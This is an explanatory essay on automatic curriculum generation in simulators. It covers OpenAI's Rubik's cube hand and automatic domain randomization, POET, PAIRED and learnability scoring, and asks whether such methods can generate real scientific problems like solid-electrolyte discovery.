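# Whether curriculum generation in simulators can extend to open-ended real-world science

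## What would it mean to generate research problems automatically?

Curriculum generation is a way of training an AI system in which a program supplies practice problems and makes them harder as the system improves. In its best-known use, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. The method was developed for tasks where practice takes little time and a program can check the answers. Most of natural science lacks both conditions, since an experiment can take months and there are no known answers to check against. If the method worked there anyway, an AI system could keep itself supplied with scientific problems.

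### A learner that sorts numbers

The mechanics are easiest to see in a simple task. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained language models to sort lists of numbers by reasoning, without running code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete try, from reading the list to giving an answer, is an attempt (the papers say "rollout" or "episode"). The score comes from a verifier, a procedure that reliably decides whether an answer is correct without human judgement. Here the verifier is a program that sorts the same list and compares the results.

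The curriculum generator is the rule that picks the lists. Longer lists have higher difficulty levels, and training starts at level zero. Once the learner has made enough attempts at the highest level in use, the program calculates the share that were correct. If that share is at least 90%, the highest level goes up by one and the count starts again. The easiest levels drop out as harder ones come in, so the learner always practises on a narrow range of levels near the limit of its ability.

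The difficulty band matters because this kind of training learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce, and Zeng and colleagues' training procedure discards the problem. When they held the difficulty fixed, the learner either ran out of useful problems early or wasted much of its effort on problems that were too hard. They then built 400 adaptive environments and used them to train a small model that its developers had already trained until more training brought little further improvement. The adaptive problems raised the model's average score across six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing.

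This set-up is convenient in two ways. The generator can often build a problem backwards from its answer. For example, it can pick a function, differentiate it, and ask the learner to recover the original. The problems also come already ordered by difficulty, since anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. People build both features into each environment by hand.

Sorting can be practiced with almost no simulated environment, but a robot hand needs a simulator, a program that computes what would happen if the fingers moved in a given way. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, give the usual reasons for training in simulators. Real-world practice is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, while simulators running in parallel can deliver billions of samples within hours. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of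 performance when something learned in a simulator is used in the real world. Another limit may be more serious for science. A simulator with adjustable settings can span a huge number of tasks, but only within the domain its designers chose to simulate, so a battery simulator that doesn't model cracks can't generate problems about them.

Jiang and colleagues also list what makes a task good for training. The learner must have room to improve on it and be able to do so efficiently, and the solution must not contradict what works elsewhere. The list does not include whether the task is worth solving.

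### Open-endedness

A sorting curriculum could run forever on longer and longer lists without surprising anyone. People who want machines to do research want something richer, and the usual word for it is "open-ended". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the word a formal definition (the title's claim is a separate matter). A system turns out a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches them arrive and keeps a statistical model for predicting later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing only the first $t$. The system shows **novelty** if

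$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a less predictable one still lies further ahead. The system is **learnable** if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

That is, the observer can predict any artifact better after seeing more of its predecessors. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. A system is open-ended for that observer when both conditions hold.

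Two examples involving televisions show why both novelty and learnability are needed. The idea comes from work on curiosity, where researchers reward a learner for reaching situations it failed to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television that changed channel at random into a maze, and learning slowed drastically. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows only static. An observer can learn the statistics of static, but after that no frame is harder to predict than the one before, so the television lacks novelty. If a remote control occasionally switches the television to an arbitrary new pattern, each switch brings something new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails.

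*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty caused by noise in the world or the sensor, which more data cannot reduce. In a real laboratory, a generator that selected problems only for how surprising their results were would probably keep proposing experiments on the noisiest instrument.

Hughes and colleagues give a research laboratory as a positive example. Its papers are the artifacts, and a student at another laboratory is the observer. A student who knows Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones.

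Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long they watch. A series of aircraft designs isn't open-ended to a mouse, which can't learn from it, or to an alien who knows so much about flight that none of the designs are new. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, a game-playing agent with some 25 billion task variants to practise on in a simulated 3D world. They call it open-ended with a horizon of about a month, because its novelty began to level off after about that much training, limited by the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. The learnability condition is also very strict, since every additional artifact has to improve the observer's predictions. Real science contains misleading papers, so it would fit better under the weaker version that Hughes and colleagues also suggest, in which a longer history must be unlikely to make prediction worse.

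A more awkward gap in the definition is that neither inequality requires truth or usefulness, so a long and ingenious series of papers on an imaginary chemistry could satisfy both. Hughes and colleagues place "interestingness" in the observer's choice of error measure. This is coherent, but it means the definition needs a judgement of what matters as an input and cannot supply one.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a related objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about the environment a learner needs to reach a given level of reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is the smallest mutual information $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ between the unknown facts $\theta$ and a choice of action $A$ that earns at least $\rho$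 on average. An environment is open-ended if some learner can keep the bit-equivalent of its reward growing in proportion to time. Choosing from a fixed list never qualifies, because naming one of $n$ options takes at most $\log n$ of information. This definition addresses the objection about improvement, but it assumes that somebody has already written down the reward.

### The search for a battery electrolyte

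In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) develop their argument through one example, the search for a solid-state battery electrolyte. An electrolyte is the material that ions travel through between a battery's electrodes. Today's lithium-ion batteries use a flammable liquid, and a solid electrolyte should make batteries safer and let them store more energy.

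The case is useful because feedback is slow and imperfect. Bisht and colleagues point out that in mathematics, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. For a candidate electrolyte, a calculation with density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method for materials, takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, meaning an easily obtained score that stands in for it. Making the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

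Fast calculations can narrow a large set of candidates considerably. Thakur, Ercole and Marzari (2026), in *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles*, started with more than 30,000 known lithium-containing structures and narrowed them to about 1,000 electrical insulators. They simulated lithium motion in these with a simplified method, 200 to 500 times faster than the full quantum-mechanical one, then ran the full simulation on the best 60 or so. They discuss the nine fastest conductors in detail. One of these, Li₇NbO₆, has a predicted conductivity of about 5 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature, which would be very good.

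This search is not open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's measure, however long it runs, because picking one structure out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits. The researchers also dropped every compound containing hydrogen because the fast simulation cannot handle atoms lighter than lithium. They chose not to calculate electrochemical stability or compatibility with the electrodes, reasoning that conductivity is the most critical property and that coatings can mitigate some of the other problems. Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* that experience has shown high conductivity alone does not make a practical electrolyte, and that many failures begin where electrolyte and electrode meet. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them cannot be settled by calculation.

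Even laboratory measurements of the same material can differ widely. In *How Certain Are the Reported Ionic Conductivities of Thiophosphate-Based Solid Electrolytes?*, Ohno, Bernges and colleagues (2020) sent identical powders to several research groups and had each measure them in its usual way. For the most conductive powder, the results ranged from 1.3 to 5.8 mS/cm, a spread nearly as large as the conductivity that Thakur and colleagues predict for Li₇NbO₆. The two best materials had such similar median values that the study could hardly rank them.

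*Toward Robust Ionic Conductivity Determination of Sulfide-Based Solid Electrolytes for Solid-State Batteries* (Kalyk, Pescara and colleagues, 2025) shows how such trouble arises in measuring conductivity. The powder reacts for two weeks at 550 °C. Researchers then press it into a pellet, attach contacts, record its electrical response over a range of frequencies and fit a circuit model to get a resistance $R$. The conductivity is $d/(RA)$, where $d$ is the pellet's thickness and $A$ is the electrode area. The formula is simple, but the pressing, the contacts and the fitting can all change the result.

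Published data have the same problem. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) reports that, for one large electrolyte database, collecting conductivity values was often easier than interpreting them. Cheng and colleagues note that failed syntheses are rarely published in a structured form.

### Exercises, experiments and research problems

Suppose someone offers a machine that generates problems for electrolyte research. The offer could mean three quite different things.

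Generating research problems automatically could mean generating *practice exercises with known answers*. A program invents an imaginary electrolyte, sets the energy barrier that its ions must cross, computes the measurements such a material would give, and has the learner work out the barrier from them. The program can mark the answer instantly because it chose the barrier. This is the same kind of exercise as the sorting task, but with more physics. The learner may gain real skill, but nobody learns anything about a real electrolyte.

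Generating research problems automatically could mean choosing *experiments within a problem that people have set*. For example, people want higher conductivity from a certain family of compounds, and the system picks a composition and a firing temperature, gets a result, and picks again. No one knows the results in advance, so this does produce knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 and puts such systems at Level 3, where people still specify the objective and the available actions.

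Or it could mean generating *new research problems*. One example is whether conductivity still holds these batteries back or the interface now does. Another is whether a sample that conducts far worse than calculated is just a bad pellet, or whether the accepted picture of how the ions move is wrong. A system that raised such questions unprompted, and raised the ones that mattered, would be near King's Level 5. King judges that present systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. The border between Levels 4 and 5 is blurry, because Level 4 covers systems that form subsidiary questions inside a broad domain chosen by people, and a good deal of ordinary human research would fit that description too.

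New research problems are especially hard to check, and slow results are only part of the reason. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish two difficulties. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but the answer is late or expensive, as with a drug that needs years of trials. Electrolyte experiments mostly have this difficulty, in addition to their messy measurements. In other cases, no existing standard can measure a new idea's value, because that value lies in later work the idea makes possible. Entropy is one of their examples.

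A generator has to choose its next problem now, even if the worth of a good question does become clear after a very long delay. Cao and Yang argue that the standard for judging that worth may not exist yet either. Bisht and colleagues likewise treat choosing problems as a different activity from solving them, one that involves weighing theoretical significance against tractability, need and resources. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) also attributes much of the difficulty of research to working out which problems are worth solving and how to frame them.

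People regularly treat evidence about one of these three things as evidence about another. Bisht and colleagues dispute the argument that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which proposes crystal structures, show full scientific autonomy to be within reach. AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had stated formally fifty years earlier, with an agreed test of success. GNoME searched for crystals that met a stability criterion a computer could calculate. It proposed 2.2 million, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time of publication. Both are large achievements in solving problems that people had posed. The label "open-ended" can lead to the same mistake, since AdA earned it by training on exercises for a month. People can also make the mistake in reverse, because a system that cannot choose a worthwhile problem may still be very good at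 running experiments on one. Bisht and colleagues have doubts about autonomy but accept that current systems are useful collaborators.

Curriculum generators clearly work for exercises, but can they extend to real experiments, and from there to research problems? If they fail at either step, does that favour agents over non-agentic systems? An agent chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal and adjusts to the results with little human direction. A non-agentic system makes predictions or answers questions and leaves the decisions to people or to fixed procedures. An agent in a laboratory would get real results to learn from, but it would have no better way than anyone else to tell whether it had asked a good question.

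## How did OpenAI's robot hand get its training problems?

Each training problem for OpenAI's robot hand combined a goal, such as giving the top face of the cube a quarter turn, with a simulated world that had its own gravity, friction and cube size. A fixed random rule supplied the goals throughout training. The curriculum generator changed only the physical conditions of the worlds, making them harder as training went on.

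The hand practised in odd simulated worlds because one that could cope with thousands of slightly wrong versions of physics might also cope with the right one. According to OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the project began in May 2017 and the simulated hand was solving the cube by that July. It took another year to get a real hand to turn a solid block, and the real hand didn't solve the cube until October 2019. Irpan, a robot-learning researcher who wrote a long commentary on the project, thought the work was interesting only because it ran on a real robot.

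### The hand and its tasks

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes a five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand with 20 motor-driven joints. A neural network called the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the cube about twelve times a second and set how far each joint should move. The policy earned reward for bringing the cube closer to each goal and a bonus of 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. Because the simulator held the exact position of every piece, a few lines of code could score each movement. An attempt ended when the policy reached 50 goals, dropped the cube or ran out of time.

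OpenAI used two tasks. The easier one, carried over from 2018, was to turn a solid block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a random target orientation, then repeat this for the next target. The other used a Rubik's cube, and each goal was either a quarter turn of the top face or a "flip" that brings another face to the top. Whenever the faces were lined up, the program selected each kind of goal half the time.

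During training, the hand practised random turns and flips of the cube rather than solving a scrambled one. On the real robot, a conventional program called the Kociemba solver worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy carried them out one at a time.

### How automatic domain randomization works

Domain randomization means training in many versions of a simulator whose physical settings vary at random. OpenAI had used it for the block in 2018, and people chose the range for each setting. Narrow ranges didn't prepare the hand for the real world, and wide ones made the task too hard to learn, so finding workable ranges took months of going back and forth between simulator and robot. In automatic domain randomization (ADR), a program chooses the ranges.

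Write $\lambda_i$ for the $i$-th setting. The program draws it uniformly from a range $[\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H]$. At the start the two ends coincide, at a value that OpenAI calibrated against the real hand, so there is only one world to practise in. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a complete world, with every setting taken from its present range.
2. Pick one setting at random, toss a coin for its lower or upper end, and fix the setting exactly at that boundary.
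3. Run an attempt in this world and store the number of goals reached in a buffer that belongs to that boundary.
4. When the buffer holds 240 results, average them and empty it. If the average is at least 20, move the boundary outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the boundary inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone.

About half of all attempts followed this procedure. In the rest, every setting came from within its range. The policy trained on both kinds of attempt.

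This is close to the rule that Zeng and colleagues later used for sorting lists, but ADR can also narrow its range of problems again, and it never drops the easy ones. A hand that has learned to handle a slippery cube still trains on ordinary ones. That makes sense here because nobody knows in advance which part of the range matches the real world.

To track how far the ranges have spread, Akkaya and colleagues use the entropy of the distribution, averaged over its $d$ settings:

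$$\mathcal{H}(P_\phi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right).$$

The formula is simple because the program draws each setting independently from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has density $1/w$, so its entropy is $\log w$, and the entropies of independent settings add. The unit is nats per dimension (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). An entropy of zero means a typical width of 1 in the program's internal units. The best block policy reached 0.393, a typical width of $e^{0.393}\approx 1.5$, while an early snapshot at −0.881 had a typical width of about 0.4. Entropy is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a wide range on a setting that hardly affects the task counts as much as an equally wide range on one that matters.

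Gravity makes a good worked example. The program computes the gravity of a simulated world as

$$\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{g}_0 + \mathbf{u}\,e^{\lambda-1},$$

where $\mathbf{g}_0$ is ordinary gravity, 9.8 m/s² downward, and $\mathbf{u}$ is an arrow of length one pointing in a random direction. The second term is an extra pull of size $e^{\lambda-1}$. At $\lambda=0$ it is about 0.37 m/s², so by this formula there is a slight disturbance even at zero, although the paper describes the starting point as free of randomization. Each outward step of 0.02 makes the largest pull about 2% stronger.

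By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², which takes an extra pull of about 4 m/s², or $\lambda = 1+\ln 4 \approx 2.39$. Starting from zero, the upper boundary needs some 120 outward steps to reach that value. Each step requires 240 attempts with gravity held at the boundary, so the upper boundary alone required almost 29,000 sufficiently successful attempts, and more if it ever retreated. With the lower boundary still at zero, gravity would contribute $\ln 2.39 \approx 0.87$ to the sum in the entropy formula. The extra pull can also come from the side, and at full strength it tilts gravity by up to 24 degrees.

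ADR can only widen ranges for effects that somebody has put into the simulator. To stand in for the missing effects, Akkaya and colleagues added a small neural network that interfered with the hand's commands and pushed the cube around. The network had random weights, redrawn for each attempt, and ADR controlled how strongly it interfered. They also tried training the network to be as disruptive as possible, but random networks worked better. They thought this was because variety mattered more than how disruptive the network was.

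Randomization was also essential for vision, but automating it added little. A second neural network estimated the cube's position from three camera images, and it trained entirely on computer-drawn pictures. A version trained without randomized lighting, colours and camera angles misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on simulated images but by 129 degrees on real ones. With hand-set randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 on real ones. The best ADR version reduced the error on real images to 7.5 degrees.

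Training for the cube accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

### Results on the real hand

For the block, Akkaya and colleagues measured how many targets in a row each policy reached, up to 50. The figures below are averages over 500 attempts in simulation and 10 on the robot.

| Block policy | ADR entropy | Simulation | Robot |
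|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as measured in 2018 | – | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-set ranges, 14 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR after 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR after 4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR after 14 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, long run (XL) | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, longest run (XXL) | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

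Scores in simulation were a poor predictor of scores on the real robot. The policy trained with hand-set ranges scored 42.5 in simulation, close to the best ADR policy's 46.7, but only 2.7 on the robot, where the ADR policy scored 32.0.

That last comparison favors ADR, because the best policy also trained far longer and with more computing power. The fair comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the ADR policy that trained for the same 14 days on the same hardware with the same settings. ADR still did much better, scoring 13.3 against 2.7 for the hand-set ranges. But those ranges were out of date. OpenAI had tuned them to its 2018 robot and simulator, when they gave 18.8, and then changed both without retuning the ranges. Two weeks of ADR did not beat that earlier hand-tuned result, though it avoided the need to retune every time the equipment changed, and with much more training ADR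 scored well above 18.8.

Even the best policy was erratic. In four of its ten attempts it reached all 50 targets, in two more it reached more than 40, and in the other four it dropped or lost the block after 13 or fewer targets.

To test the hand on the cube, the researchers had it apply one fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as undoing the scramble and easier to set up. The scramble took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, for a total of 43 goals. No position of the cube requires more than 26 quarter turns, so this was close to a worst case. In most of these tests, the hand held a modified Giiker cube, a commercial cube with built-in sensors that sent the angle of each face over Bluetooth, while cameras tracked the cube's position.

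With that cube, the best policy completed the full scramble in two of ten attempts and at least half of it in six. One other attempt ended at 42 goals, one move short. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. When the face angles also had to come from the cameras, the policy never completed the scramble and got halfway in two of ten attempts. The two-week policies averaged only 1.8 goals on the cube with hand-set ranges and 3.8 with ADR, so most of the performance the public saw came from the months of extra training.

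### Did the gradual order matter?

Akkaya and colleagues checked whether the ranges had to widen gradually or could have been wide from the start. They trained one block policy with ADR and four others from scratch with the ranges fixed at widths that ADR had reached at different stages. They gave all five the same training time and tested them in simulation on the old hand-set ranges. The ADR policy reached high scores much sooner than any of the others, and the fixed-range policies learned more slowly the wider their ranges were.

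They suspect that if the ranges were wide enough, an untrained model would never begin to learn, much as training the sorting model on lists that were too long was wasted. The test covers only the simulated block, but it shows fairly cleanly that the order of the problems helped, not just their variety.

### Learning on the job

OpenAI also hoped that ADR would teach the policy to work out which world it was in, since a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate way of handling every possible world. The policy could do this in principle because it had a memory, an internal state that carried information from one moment to the next. Its weights stayed fixed on the robot, so any adjustment had to happen in that memory.

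Akkaya and colleagues looked for such adjustment in 10,000 simulated attempts. The policy needed about 1.6 seconds longer for its first flip than for later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Some of that delay came from awkward starting positions. But when the researchers wiped the policy's memory mid-attempt, with the cube already well placed in the hand, the flips slowed again and then sped back up. Suddenly changing the physics had a similar effect. Disabling a random joint made failures much more common. They became rarer as the attempt went on, but performance never fully returned to that of an undamaged hand.

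OpenAI then trained a small separate network to judge, from the policy's memory alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy rose from chance at the start of an attempt to more than 80% after a few seconds, even though the policy was never explicitly trained to record size. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%, hardly better than chance, perhaps because mass makes little difference when the hand moves a Rubik's cube slowly. Block policies with higher ADR entropy stored more information about size, with accuracy of 83% for the highest-entropy policy and 68% for the lowest. But the higher-entropy policies had also trained longer, so their wider ranges may not fully explain the difference.

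This is good evidence that the policy measured its surroundings and adapted to them. However, it measured only where those surroundings fell within a range of environments that people had specified.

The demonstrations on the real robot suggest that the hand could tolerate some conditions outside that family. OpenAI's team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a stuffed giraffe. The hand had not trained under any of these conditions, but it still managed several turns and flips under each one. The team took no measurements, so it is unknown how much the glove reduced performance.

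### What people supplied

In its announcement, OpenAI credits ADR with expanding the ranges "with no human intervention" and removing the need for domain knowledge. ADR did expand the ranges by itself, but the claim about domain knowledge is hard to accept, given how much people had to decide before ADR could run.

OpenAI's team chose the task, the reward and the rule that produced the goals. They chose which physical quantities to vary and wrote the formula for applying each one in the simulator, including the exponential in the gravity example. They also set the thresholds, the step size and the size of the buffers. Kociemba's program supplied the moves. During the months of training, the team kept improving the simulator, the ADR procedure and the shape of the network, and developed a way to copy a trained policy into a new network so that each change preserved the progress so far.

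Building the simulator took a lot of work. The simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 ways to move. It jammed too easily with perfectly sharp edges, so the researchers bevelled each one by 1.425 mm. They made no serious attempt to match a real cube's friction and springiness, and relied on ADR for that instead, but they worked harder to match the hand. They recorded the real hand's joints as it moved freely and found that the simulated joints moved visibly differently. They then added simulated tendons and pulleys, and adjusted the settings until the simulated joints moved more like the real ones. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, this raised the average number of face turns on the real robot from 4.8 to 14.3, over ten attempts with each version. That gain, which came from people comparing the simulation with the real hand, is about as large as anything ADR achieved on the block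 in two weeks.

### The argument in 2019

Much of the public dispute was about the word "solve". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, objected that a ready-made program had found the solution, that the success rate was low, that the sensors in the cube had helped, and that the skill did not carry over to other objects. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that Marcus found the work impressive but thought OpenAI should have called it "manipulating" a cube. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus classed the system as a hybrid of symbolic program and learned control, and said OpenAI had not presented it as one.

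Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, replied more specifically that there were also results without the sensors, though weaker ones, and that the limit was the vision system. When Marcus wrote that the success rate for a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba replied "Not true Gary". Marcus was right about the full scramble, based on the ten attempts in OpenAI's own paper, but Zaremba may have been thinking of the two attempts that got halfway.

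The complaint about the solver is the weaker one, because OpenAI named Kociemba's algorithm in both the text and a footnote of its announcement. Also, as Irpan points out, knowing which face to turn doesn't make it easier for the hand to turn it. Irpan was more bothered by the sensors, because the announcement did not make clear that the 60% figure depended on them.

Roboticists raised the more important question of how widely the method would apply. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI said that few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's cube and that the approach could lead to widespread use of robots. Dmitry Berenson, a specialist in robot manipulation at the University of Michigan, saw separate tasks with some shared components and "a huge amount of engineering here to make each new task work". The project's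 history supports Berenson. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, describe the approach as largely the same as in 2018 apart from ADR, but moving from the block to the cube still took 14 months.

Irpan's technical objection applies well beyond robot hands. If a simulator leaves out electromagnetism, no amount of variation in friction or mass will reproduce the force between two magnets. Randomization compensates for errors in the quantities a simulator includes, and it may compensate for some missing effects by luck or through techniques like the random networks. Irpan concluded that randomization saves engineers' time by using more computing time, and that how much it saves for a given amount of computing depends on how easily people can model the task.

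### Hand manipulation since 2019

OpenAI later left robotics research. According to The Robot Report, Zaremba's view is that the first thing to ask about any proposed use of AI is whether there is enough data to train a model. Others kept using simulators, at much lower cost. At the chip company NVIDIA, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated the block task in *DeXtreme* with a four-fingered hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. They trained on 8 graphics processors, while OpenAI had used 32 and a cluster of 400 servers. Using only ordinary cameras, they beat OpenAI's best camera-based results and came close to those it had obtained with motion-capture markers, though the different hands make the comparison inexact.

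OpenAI's researchers kept ADR and published the ranges it found. The friction of the block, for example, began at 0.3 to 0.9 times its normal value and ended at 0.01 to 1.6 times. They noted that because ADR tests one boundary at a time, it never checks whether the policy can handle several extremes at once. As a partial remedy, they ran eight copies of ADR side by side so that each could find its own combination of ranges. ADR could not adjust some settings, such as the size of the block, which kept a fixed range because the simulator could not change the shape of objects while running.

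ADR was still in use in late 2026. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses knowledge of human hand postures to guide a simulated hand's exploration. It trains the hand on the DeXtreme task with ADR as the curriculum and reports progress in the same unit, nats per dimension. Other simulator-trained hands have learned skills that depend on touch. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes a 12-joint hand that holds objects with a commanded grip force and turns them in its fingers, with no further training on the real robot.

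*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field up to November 2026, still treats reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for turning objects within the hand. For other skills, many developers now rely on recordings of people, made with instrumented gloves or head-mounted cameras. Pei finds little evidence so far that contact-heavy skills can transfer between hands of different shapes without new training. Berenson's doubts in 2019 were partly about this kind of transfer.

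People now need to supply somewhat less for this kind of training. In DrEureka, a 2024 system, a language model writes the reward function and proposes the randomization ranges based on how an early policy performs under altered physics. OpenAI's engineers did both jobs in 2018. People still provide DrEureka with a task description and a simulator.

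## What do curriculum generators need that a laboratory does not give?

Most curriculum generators find suitable problems by trial and error. A program makes up candidate problems, the learner attempts them, and the program keeps those of the right difficulty. In a simulator this can take seconds, but in a laboratory it could take years. Researchers in a laboratory also can't return an experiment to an earlier state or choose the hidden facts that make a problem easy or hard.

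ADR only widens ranges of physical settings. Other generators choose problems in more elaborate ways, but they depend on much the same conditions.

### How other generators choose problems

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that a program generated during training. Eight numbers and a random seed define each course. The numbers set the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.

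POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course (230 counts as solving it), the program makes copies of the course, slightly changing some of the numbers that define it. It tests a walker on each copy and discards the copy if the walker scores below 50 or above 300. It favours the most novel of the remaining courses and gives each course it admits its own walker, which then trains there.

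POET also regularly tries walkers on each other's courses. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy, on a course with small stumps, learned to stand up and jump. When POET tried the copy on the flat course, the copy outperformed the original and replaced it. The upright walker eventually scored 349 there, against 309 for the crouching one with the same amount of computing. With these swaps turned off, POET solved none of the courses that the researchers classed as extremely challenging.

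Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked with mazes. A program that places walls at random rarely builds anything maze-like, and a program rewarded for making the learner fail tends to wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second learner (the antagonist, $A$) alongside the first (the protagonist, $P$). It rewards the maze-building program for the difference between their scores $U$:

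$$\text{regret} \approx U(A) - U(P).$$

If a maze has no route to the goal, both learners fail and the program gets no reward. It also gets none if both solve the maze equally well. Its reward is highest when the antagonist solves the maze and the protagonist doesn't, which shows that the maze is solvable and that the protagonist has something to learn. Strictly, regret is how far a score falls below the best possible one, so the antagonist stands in for a perfect player.

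Later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the learner's own scores and predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two popular estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task and found that they tracked success rate instead of regret. Learners were therefore spending much of their time on problems they had already mastered. The researchers proposed ranking problems by a simpler quantity, the learnability score:

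$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the learner's success rate on the problem. The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no result, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is. It peaks at 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and is zero for problems that the learner always or never solves.

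By default, their program draws 5,000 random problems, has the learner attempt them all, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the training problems then come from this set until the next search. This method beat the regret-based methods in all four domains they tested.

AdA, DeepMind's game-playing agent, came closer to practising science. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a simulated world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Many involve rules about what happens when objects come close to each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube. The program can hide such rules, so that AdA has to discover them by trying combinations, which the team likens to "a toy version of experimental chemistry". In one version of the curriculum, the program runs each new task with AdA and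 with a dummy player that does nothing, then compares their scores to decide whether AdA could learn from the task.

### Five requirements

These generators rank problems differently, but they share most of their requirements:

- **A space of problems that someone can write down.** POET has its eight numbers, PAIRED has the positions of walls, and AdA's world has a small formal language for goals and rules.
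- **Cheap repeated attempts.** The generator has to find out how well the learner does on a problem before deciding whether to use it.
- **Resets.** Each attempt has to start from a state that the program chooses.
- **Automatic scoring.** POET measures mostly how far the walker gets, and AdA earns reward only while a true-or-false condition holds.
- **A simulated world close enough to the real one.** POET's walkers never leave the simulator, so this doesn't matter for them, but it mattered a great deal for OpenAI's hand.

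The search for a battery electrolyte meets the first requirement fairly well, at least for experiments within a problem that people have set. A recipe consists of elements, their proportions, and a firing temperature and time, and a program can vary these as easily as POET varies terrain. It is much less clear what a program would vary to come up with the question of whether conductivity still limits these batteries' performance.

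Automatic scoring is possible but rough. Software can convert an electrical measurement into a conductivity, but laboratories can get very different results from the same powder. Suppose several laboratories share the task of making a sample with a conductivity above 3 mS/cm. A material with readings scattered on both sides of that threshold might pass about half the time whatever the learner does, and it would then get the highest possible learnability score.

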